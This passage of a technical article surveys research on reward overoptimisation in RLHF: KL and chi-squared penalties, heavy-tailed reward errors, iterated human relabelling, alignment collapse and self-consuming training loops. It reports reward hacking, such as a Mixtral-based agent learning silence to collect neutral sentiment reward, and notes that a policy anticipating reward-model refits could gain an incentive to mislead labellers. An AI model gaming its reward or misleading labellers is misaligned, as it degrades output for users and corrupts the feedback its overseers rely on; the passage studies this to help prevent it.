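Ackermann and colleagues did better still by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. Accuracy with the model judge reached 67.8%, and on AlpacaFarm the largest model's win rate rose to 59.2%, against 52.8% with a KL penalty. This may be the better way to raise scores. But it doesn't limit how far the policy moves, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong.

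How much divergence should developers allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of labels. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reference knows nothing about them. If training uses M comparisons and the policy moves at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

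σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of up to 2σ, and it takes 8 nats to allow 4σ. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement can't raise the limit, and the policy risks fitting errors in the reward model.

Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify moving only about 2.3 nats further from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Their theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance. In an adaptive loop, new comparisons usually depend on what the policy has learned, and they leave that case open.

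### Rare answers with enormous scores

If the reward has no fixed range, the penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−st) with s above zero, and light-tailed otherwise.

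Suppose the reference policy's learned rewards are heavy-tailed and have a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target and any divergence above zero, some policy stays within that divergence of the reference and has an average learned reward above the target. The proof covers language models whose score depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy's gain in true reward shrinks to zero as its divergence does, so its learned reward can grow without limit while its answers end up no better on average than the reference's. The result doesn't require errors in the learned reward to be independent of the true reward.

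Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^−2. The reference then gives an answer that scores above a million once in a trillion attempts. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of about

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.02 nats.

Its average reward rises by at least 1,000. Even with β = 1,000, far above anything developers use, the penalty would be only 20. The penalty is smaller still for rarer answers with higher scores. A policy that gives answers scoring above a billion one time in a million also gains at least 1,000, and moves only about 0.00003 nats from the reference policy. In the earlier derivation, this means Z is infinite, so no best policy exists at any β.

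With light tails, a policy must move much further from the reference to reach extreme scores. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, moving 0.1% of answers above a score of a million would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero. They assume that the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, that the true reward has no upper limit, and that the learned reward has a continuous distribution.

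Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked mostly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy, and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny share of possible texts, but it found none that would raise the average reward a lot with only a small move from the reference policy, as in the example.

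Light tails don't guarantee that optimising the reward model's score improves the true reward, because errors in real reward models probably depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones, and the noise is larger than the real differences in quality. The highest scores then go to ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality, although the true reward and the error are both light-tailed. They suspect that some such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation at all.

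Clipping the scores would rule out the heavy-tailed failure and restore the limit on likelihood ratios. Its drawbacks depend on the task. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A reference that only imitates people

The penalty keeps the policy close to a model that only approximates the people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can go wrong as a result. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the policy can be close to the model, and the model close to those people, while the policy is still far from them.

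Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time because its training data can't rule the action out. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the measure used in training. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

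The gap is widest in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a rival that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue the highest possible reward. Both fit all the data before the event equally well, so the rival loses weight only for its extra code. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the rival has about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that adopts the rival's predicted behaviour after the event therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

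More data about people barely increases this penalty. Each new experience leaves one fewer unprecedented event, but some simple events still haven't happened, and the complexity of the simplest of these grows extremely slowly as data accumulates.

No real model is an imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent's design kept its total divergence from Mixtral within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

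With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Its silence as teacher led to silence from the student, and an empty student reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty lines used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further empty line used almost none. The 10-nat agent did the same, but less completely. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

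A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they're right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model of them. The experiment shows that a fairly tight budget can allow a complete change of behaviour, and that longer conversations don't weaken the change. Developers who track the average divergence per word-piece could easily miss it. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

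The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people, which an ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee.

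Cohen and colleagues show that the true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for keeping a hypothesis is low enough, and that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, even approximately. It would also need people on call, and keeping an agent close to human behaviour may prevent it from performing as well as it could.

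### What a limit costs in reward

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning and earn reward only for a correct final answer. It defines language drift as the divergence of human language from the model, averaged over prompts. Training on final answers alone can let drift grow without limit, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, while fine-tuning on example texts keeps drift below a fixed ceiling. That is a good argument for some tie to human text. But the paper also proves that for every cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward, so any cap gives up some reward.

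The proof assumes that texts have a maximum length and that people and the model both give every possible text a nonzero probability. The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so drift grows to infinity as the model's probability of giving those answers falls to zero.

This measure runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people get it right 60% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of 1.2 nats. At 99.99% the drift is 3.0 nats, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. With the people's answers as the reference, the usual penalty for a model that is always right is only 0.51 nats. A budget below that would still reduce the reward, but a modest budget above it would allow a perfect score.

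The theorem also doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is. In this example, increasing the drift from 1.2 to 3.0 nats raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a cap could reduce accuracy only slightly. The drift can also come entirely from the final answers, so the proof alone doesn't show that a model must write unreadable reasoning to earn a high reward.

### Charging more for rare answers

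The KL penalty undercharges for rare answers because it grows only with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(policy, reference) = Σ policy(y) × (policy(y) / reference(y) − 1).

In the heavy-tailed example, a policy has a 0.1% chance of giving answers that the reference gives once in a trillion attempts. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

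Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this divergence when training on a fixed set of comparisons. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop the policy from fitting noise where comparisons are sparse. Their method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It guarantees that the policy will perform comparably to any other policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover most policies badly. The guarantee is for one fixed dataset and doesn't automatically extend to a loop that keeps collecting new data.

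Laidlaw and colleagues offer a guarantee about true reward. They ask only that the learned reward and the true reward be positively correlated on the reference policy's own answers. The two may disagree wildly on answers that the reference never gives. If the correlation is c, and we measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (learned gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)).

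With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a learned gain of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. Staying at the reference makes the expression in brackets zero, so the policy that maximises this expression can't have a lower true reward than the reference, though it may not have a higher one. The theorem also requires both rewards to have finite variance, a condition the heavy-tailed example doesn't meet.

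For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences from the reference policy in the situations the agent reaches as well as in its choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy made choices close to the reference's, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee a gain in true reward. In the simulation, the true reward was −72,600 for the reference policy and −599,000 for a policy trained with no penalty. A KL penalty on choices raised it to −73,400, and a chi-squared penalty on situations and choices together raised it to −47,600.

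When a chatbot gives one answer per prompt, its answer doesn't affect which situations it meets later, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared divergence matters. The gold reward was 16.9 with chi-squared and 16.8 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs.

The right strength for the chi-squared penalty depends on c, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, and c changes whenever developers retrain the reward model. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the coefficient on √χ² has to rise from 0.6 to 0.95 standard deviations of the learned reward. The loop can't measure c without the true reward, so someone has to judge a sample of the reference policy's answers.

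## The case for new human comparisons in every round

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it leaves the reward model's mistakes in place. Supporters of regular relabelling want to correct those mistakes. They argue that this requires people to look at the policy's latest answers, because the answers that expose a mistake often don't exist until the policy has learned to exploit it.

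Human comparisons correct a reward model in proportion to how wrong its predictions were, even if nobody has described the error or decided beforehand to look for it. Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer 3 points above a concise one, which under the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that labellers will choose the padded answer 95% of the time. If they choose it only 40% of the time, the average loss has a slope of 0.55 with respect to the score difference, so fitting reduces that difference. Fitting stops when the prediction matches the labellers' choices, with the padded answer 0.41 points below the concise one.

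### From video clips to weekly updates

Collecting new human comparisons during training dates back to the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. They trained a reward model on these choices while the agent trained on the model's predictions, so new clips showed the agent's latest behaviour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

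To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The agents then sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, an agent could learn to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless volleys. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training to improve performance and to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

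The test did not rule out another explanation. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *on learning to summarize*, a commenter pointed out that the 2017 agents had no KL penalty, which might be enough to explain their behaviour. The commenter also guessed that larger models on more realistic tasks would learn rewards that generalise better, which would let developers collect labels in batches.

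Collecting comparisons in batches became the usual pattern for language models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new comparisons from crowdworkers, and called this iterated online RLHF. They restarted the policy from the same early model each time. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they had crowdworkers talk to several snapshots at once from different rounds and points in training.

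Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a static dataset, but the resulting policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To address these differences, Bai and colleagues compared two more runs, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose training mixture included the newer comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits this project and Meta's Llama 2 with showing that the iterated method can significantly improve a model. The same cycle also works outside chat. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with an agent that builds towers on request, starting from human feedback on 55,000 episodes.

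### How often developers still ask people

The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 leave much of the grading to their models, but one Meta product still depends on human graders. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of these models between January 2024 and April 2025. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies, and in late 2024 the batches of new comparisons were 25 to 41 days apart.

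After each batch, the developers retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. They then measured how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on every batch. The table gives the percentages for comparisons based on existing conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

| Latest batch in the training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
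|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model beat guessing by 22.5 points on its own batch but by only 7.2 points on the October one. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the same model scored between 50% and 51% on the later batches, which is about chance. These results strongly suggest that a reward model can go out of date within weeks. However, the policy was not the only thing that changed, since the product also gained features such as image generation and its users' conversations may have shifted.

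Retraining on all the data did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on old comparisons. The December model was slightly more accurate on the September batch than the September model had been. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so that labels from different months didn't contradict each other.

Even with new comparisons every month or so, the policy could overoptimise within a round. The reward model usually preferred a new version's replies to the previous version's 50% to 65% of the time. For version 12, the figure was 70.7% on user conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long test with users, engagement among those who chatted fell by 2.9%. The developers had also seen a jump in emoji use. They reduced it in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the data mix, and they now try to keep the reward model's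 preference for a new version below 65%. Annotation helped to repair the fault, but the developers found it through measurements separate from the annotation.

Better comparisons can't fix every habit a policy develops. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which a corrected reward model wouldn't prevent.

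Comparisons also measure only what annotators are asked to judge. Meta asked its annotators to choose the more engaging reply because it wanted people to use the characters more. A reward model could predict those choices perfectly and still favour replies that don't benefit users.

### Four rounds with a stand-in for people

Meta's results can't show how the policy would have turned out without new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues could test this because they used a gold reward in place of people. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning in each round and regularly checked it on 2,000 held-out instructions. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

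With a single round of comparisons, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats from the supervised starting model. With β set to 0.0001, the KL penalty for moving 200 nats was only 0.02 units of reward, so it barely restrained the policy. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted the policy from the supervised model.

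Joining the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. The advantage was clear between about 50 and 200 nats and already visible in the second round. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons did less well. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the training set the same size did slightly better than that, but still worse than using every comparison. Making sure the sample covered every prompt changed little.

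Fresh comparisons helped even when the number of labels stayed the same. In the fourth round, the reward model fitted only to the newest data had as many labels as the first round's model, yet the policy trained on it avoided the collapse. This setting had only four seeds. Combining the data from all rounds also quadrupled the number of labels by the fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues note that larger datasets are known to reduce overoptimisation. A single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers would have helped separate the effects of quantity and freshness.

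The policy's starting point also mattered. When each round continued from the latest policy, with reward models fitted to samples from all rounds, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When each round restarted from the supervised model, with the same sampling method, results improved every round. Long training had made the continuing policy's answers less varied, so later rewards had a narrower range of answers to reinforce.

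Correcting the reward therefore doesn't necessarily correct a policy that has already learned to exploit it. Restarting removes the learned exploits, but it also discards useful progress and limits how far the policy can improve. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy. Performance improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but this method couldn't correct the most overoptimised runs.

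The size of the reward model also affected which methods worked. With 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the newest one. With 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched the results from joined data by the fourth round.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every setting. In each round, the learned scores matched the gold scores best while the policy's answers resembled those in the training data, and less well as the answers diverged from them. More rounds might not make the loop converge, either. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a small change in the model to cause only a small change in the data, but in this loop a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy.

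Real labellers would also be less consistent than a gold reward. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on the comparisons where all three agreed. When accuracy was measured against one randomly picked annotator's choice, the gain was only from 59.0% to 60.2%. A developer checking a new reward model against single opinions might hardly notice the improvement.

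### Why the old comparisons have to stay

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the standard form of the loop, in which developers add each round's human comparisons to all the earlier ones. Keeping the earlier comparisons gives the reward model more training data. It also helps because a reward model fitted only to new answers may lose the information that identified earlier faults.

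Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an amount w if it is padded. When two answers are compared, w cancels out if both are padded and is absent if both are concise, so only comparisons between a padded answer and a concise one can affect w.

Suppose the first reward model has a positive w by mistake, so the policy starts to pad. The second round contains some mixed pairs, and labellers choose the concise answers, which makes w negative and stops the padding. By the third round every answer is concise. If developers fit a new reward model to the third-round comparisons alone, the data don't determine w. It may come out positive again, and the padding can return even though every labeller chose correctly. Keeping the mixed pairs from the second round prevents this.

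The same cancellation can weaken a correction while a fault is still common. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that extra rounds reduced a bias but also reduced the gains in quality, because both answers in many new pairs shared the bias.

Forgetting seems to have been a minor problem in the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran, since training on a sample that included old comparisons worked only slightly better than training on the same number of new ones. Forgetting could matter more in longer loops. But if every comparison is kept, the time needed to train each reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

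### How the policy shapes the data that retrain its reward

New labels can fail to correct the loop even when every label is right. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) attributes this to the policy's control over which answers get labeled. It models the loop as a Stackelberg game in which the policy moves first, by setting how often it gives each answer, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on those answers.

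A policy that took this response into account would maximise more than its current score. For each answer y, its effective reward would be

effective reward(y) = r(y) + steering(y).

The steering term is the rate at which the policy's average learned reward would change if the reward model were refitted on data containing slightly more of answer y. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed and leaves this term out.

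A simple case shows why the missing term can matter. Suppose labellers give every answer its true score, and developers use least squares to fit a reward model that includes an adjustable constant. The model's errors then average to zero over the policy's answers, so after refitting, the policy's average learned reward equals its average true reward, even if the model is too crude to score individual answers well. A policy that maximised its reward after refitting would therefore maximise true reward, while one that maximised its current score might not. This argument assumes accurate labels. If the policy could mislead labellers, anticipating the refit would give it an incentive to do so.

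Gauthier and colleagues describe "alignment collapse", which can happen when training ignores the policy's influence. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated answers.

They prove that a simplified loop can also converge to the wrong point. Each answer is a point on a map, and true reward is highest at a target and falls with distance from it. The reward model is an arrow, and scores rise steadily in the direction it points. In each round, the policy moves from the origin along the arrow until a penalty for distance, which represents the KL penalty, outweighs further gains. The developers then label that one point and update the reward model. Because the point lies on the arrow's line, the update can change the arrow's length but not its direction.

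For example, let the true reward be 10 × exp(−0.3 × distance²), where distance is measured from a target 3 units from the origin. Let the arrow start 30 degrees away from the target's direction, and let the penalty be 0.1 times the squared distance from the origin. The best point on the line has a true reward of about 5.1. Under the theorem's conditions, which include small enough updates, the policy goes past this point and settles where the true reward is about 3. If nothing else affects the arrow's length, the reward model's score there is also about 3. Another label on the policy's answer would then reveal no error, even though a different answer has a true reward of 10.

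This loop has a very crude reward model, and each update uses only the newest label. Gauthier and colleagues also simulated a small neural network as the reward model, with two layers of 32 units. They trained it on the latest 50 labelled answers over 4,000 rounds. The policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away.

The collapse mostly disappeared when the reward model had 256 units in each layer. Keeping every labelled answer also let the policy approach the target, but keeping only the latest 500 didn't reliably help. In this simulation, the collapse depended on a reward model that was small and had lost its older data, so retraining on the policy's own answers doesn't inevitably cause it.

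### Training the policy to anticipate the next reward model

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose is foresighted policy optimisation, which puts the steering term back into the policy's reward. Calculating the term exactly is impractical for large models, so they use an approximation. For an answer with learned score r and true reward U, the correction is

−γ × s × (r − U),

where s measures how strongly a training step on the answer changes its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ × s is 0.5. An answer with a learned score of 8 and a true reward of 5 would then get 6.5, while an answer with a score of 4 and a true reward of 6 would get 5. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

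If γ × s were 1, the corrected reward would be U. This version needs the true reward, and anyone who had that could train on it directly. A second version, called lookahead, needs no extra labels because it replaces the unknown error with the recent change in the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score from 8 to 7, lookahead treats the answer as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

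They tested both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest reward. The reward model then updated only its final layer, using a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen Llama model. Afterwards, another language model compared the trained policies' answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

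Excluding ties, the version with access to the gold reward beat ordinary training 63.2% of the time. Much of that advantage may have come from extra information, since the correction used the gold reward on all eight answers, while ordinary training used it only to label the one selected. The gold reward was also a poor substitute for human preference because it measured the text's probability under the frozen Llama model. The policy started as that same model, so the correction may have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to where it began.

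Lookahead is the fairer test because it chose answers without consulting the gold reward. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, for a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. Its estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time, so it usually detected whether the reward model was overrating an answer, but the improvement was small. The experiment also used only one random seed, so another run might narrow or reverse the gap. For now, the case for keeping all the old comparisons and using a larger reward model is stronger. In the neural network simulation, either change prevented most of the collapse without altering how the policy trained.

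## The case for keeping a fixed set of human labels

When people compare only the current policy's answers, the policy affects which mistakes they see. Labels that people gave before training began don't have this weakness, because the loop can't change which answers those people read or which ones they preferred, however far it drifts.

Developers can use a fixed set of human labels in two ways. They can mix it into the training data every round, which pulls the loop back towards the human data because each new model has to fit the same human judgments as well as whatever the loop has produced. Or they can hold it out of training and use it to check whether the judge still agrees with people, which can reveal drift but doesn't correct it. The same label can't serve both purposes, because a judge may reproduce a label it trained on without having learned anything general.

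### What mixing guarantees

The clearest guarantees come from research on generative models that retrain on their own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop based on image services such as Midjourney. In each round, users pick one output from every group of K candidates, and the next model trains on a mixture of these picks and a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs.

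Without the reference data, the model converges to the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start and loses all others. When K is very large, t rounds of picking have the same effect as RLHF with a KL coefficient of 1/t. Each round therefore weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting version, as repeatedly replacing the reference policy does.

Reference data stop this. Let s be the share of picks in the training mixture. Picking one candidate out of K can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so

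next(y) ≤ (1 − s) × reference(y) + s × K × current(y).

If s × K is below 1 and the first model matches the reference data, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as likely as it is in the reference data. With two candidates (K = 2) and s = 1/3, the limit is 2. Ferbach and colleagues state this as a bound on the KL divergence, and in this example the bound is 0.69 nats.

The mixture also sets a floor, because next(y) is at least (1 − s) × reference(y). If a tenth of the reference pictures show birds and s is one third, at least 6.7% of the model's pictures will show birds. Neither limit depends on the reward, so both hold in an adaptive loop even if the reward changes every round and is wrong every time. Unlike the KL penalty's limit on likelihood ratios, they don't require rewards within a known range, but they do require each model to learn its training mixture exactly.

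Ferbach and colleagues tested mixing in real images using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. With no real images in the mixture, the classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward wasn't defined to favor any class. When two thirds of the mixture was real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

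### When preferences move with the model

In that work, users' preferences never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues assume this drift, though there is some evidence for it in real people.

Each output x has a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, which might record how much a picture looks like a plane or a cat. A second vector, w, describes what users like and has a length of at most 1. The reward is the dot product w · φ(x), which lies between −1 and 1. Users pick each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(τ × reward), so a larger τ makes them favor higher-reward candidates more strongly. Users who care only about planes pick a plane over a cat 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at τ = 5.

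A round updates the model and then the preferences:

p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x),

w_next = (1 − b) × w + b × (average features of p_next).

Here η is the share of training data that is synthetic, H(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower an output's probability, and b sets how quickly preferences adapt.

With no reference data (η = 1), the loop can settle on any single output, with the model producing only that output and users' preferences matching its features exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if the model produces the output often enough at the start and users' initial preferences are close enough to its features. The probability of all other outputs then shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor each round. An observer would see satisfied users and a stable model, but a different start could have led to a different output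 and equally satisfied users.

Enough reference data leave only one end state. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the same model and the same preferences from every start if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ × e^(4τ). L_p limits how strongly a change in the model's outputs can affect the next round's picks, and L_w does the same for a change in preferences. When the condition holds, each round shrinks the distance between any two runs by at least a fixed factor, so they have to meet. A limit on distance from a reference policy still leaves room for many end states, so this is a stronger kind of guarantee.

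But the condition is strict. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and 2L_w is about 218, so η must be below 1/357, which means only about 0.3% of the training data could be synthetic. Both constants shrink as τ falls, which loosens the condition. As τ approaches zero, L_p approaches 6 and L_w approaches zero, so the synthetic share must still stay below a sixth.

The theorem requires much more reference data than the loop needs. At τ = 0, users pick at random, so H(x) is 1 and each round only averages the reference data with the current outputs. The outputs therefore converge to the reference data for any η below 1.

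A case with two outputs gives a better idea of the real limit. Suppose their features are perpendicular, the reference data is split evenly between them, and the number of candidates is very large. Users' picks then multiply the odds between the outputs by exp(τ × difference in reward). At an end state, preferences equal the average features, so the difference in reward equals the difference between the two outputs' probabilities. There is exactly one end state if η is at most 1/(1 + τ/2), and there are several if η is higher.

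| τ | Largest synthetic share under the theorem | Largest share with a single end state, two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 16.7% | close to 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 29% |

Above the limit, where the loop settles again depends on where it starts. With τ = 5 and half the data synthetic, the two-output loop can settle with either output at 73%, even though the reference data are split evenly.

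Wei and colleagues ran their main experiments at τ = 5, with an image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10. When they trained it only on picked images and the simulated users began by preferring planes, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate. With 10% synthetic data, the classes stayed close to equal in both runs, even though the theorem covers only about one synthetic image in ten billion at this setting. The two-output case makes this less surprising, since 10% is well under 29%.

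The experiments provide less evidence about moving preferences. Wei and colleagues set b to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the starting preference still had 82% of its original weight. The outputs had settled, but the simulated users' preferences were still far apart, with one set mostly liking planes and the other mostly liking cats. Wei and colleagues tried faster drift only in runs without reference data.

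### The end state depends on the reference data

The reference data anchor the generator's output but not users' preferences, which match the average output once the loop converges. If developers choose reference data that people would once have disliked, the loop can still converge, with users having come to like the results.

Wei and colleagues used this dependence to design the reference data. They looked for the cheapest mix that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output each, even though users initially preferred planes. In the mix they found, each of these four classes made up 24.3% of the reference data, and cars made up the rest. With this mix and 67% synthetic data, each of the four made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output after 20 rounds. With evenly split reference data and 50% synthetic data, all four ended up below 8%.

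The floor explains the result, since 33% of 24.3% is 8%. The floor applies at every end state, so this method works without the uniqueness theorem. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the method to filter content out.

The floor fails if the model learns its training mixture badly. In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up at least 15% of the generated articles. GPT-2 had been producing only 37.5% of the amount their equations predicted, so they planned for 40% to compensate, but world news made up 14% of the articles.

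These guarantees apply to models that imitate their training data. Mixing old human comparisons into a reward model's training data is a weaker anchor, because the policy is then trained towards whichever answer scores higher. Suppose a padded answer beats a concise one in 40% of the fixed set's human comparisons, but in 90% of those labelled by a faulty judge. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of both predicts that the padded answer wins 65% of the time, so it still scores higher. Human labels would have to make up over 80% of these comparisons for the concise answer to score higher.

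A fixed set of human labels becomes a smaller share of the training data as the loop runs. If developers start with 1,000 human comparisons and add 1,000 from the judge each round, human labels are only a fifth of the data after four rounds. To keep the anchor from weakening, developers have to give the human labels more weight as the other data grow.

### Human examples in a self-training loop

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which adds a small fixed set of human data to a training loop where the model otherwise writes its own questions. R-Few is built on R-Zero, whose scores fell after a few rounds of training on its own majority answers. The human data was drawn at random from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers from the web. One version used 1% of the collection (about 2,300 items), and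 another used 5% (about 11,600).

The human data are used at two points. When the challenger writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five human examples, chosen at random. With zero examples it can explore freely, as in R-Zero. The solver then trains on both human and synthetic questions, with extra weight on the human ones. A filter keeps questions of medium difficulty, measured by how often the solver answers them correctly.

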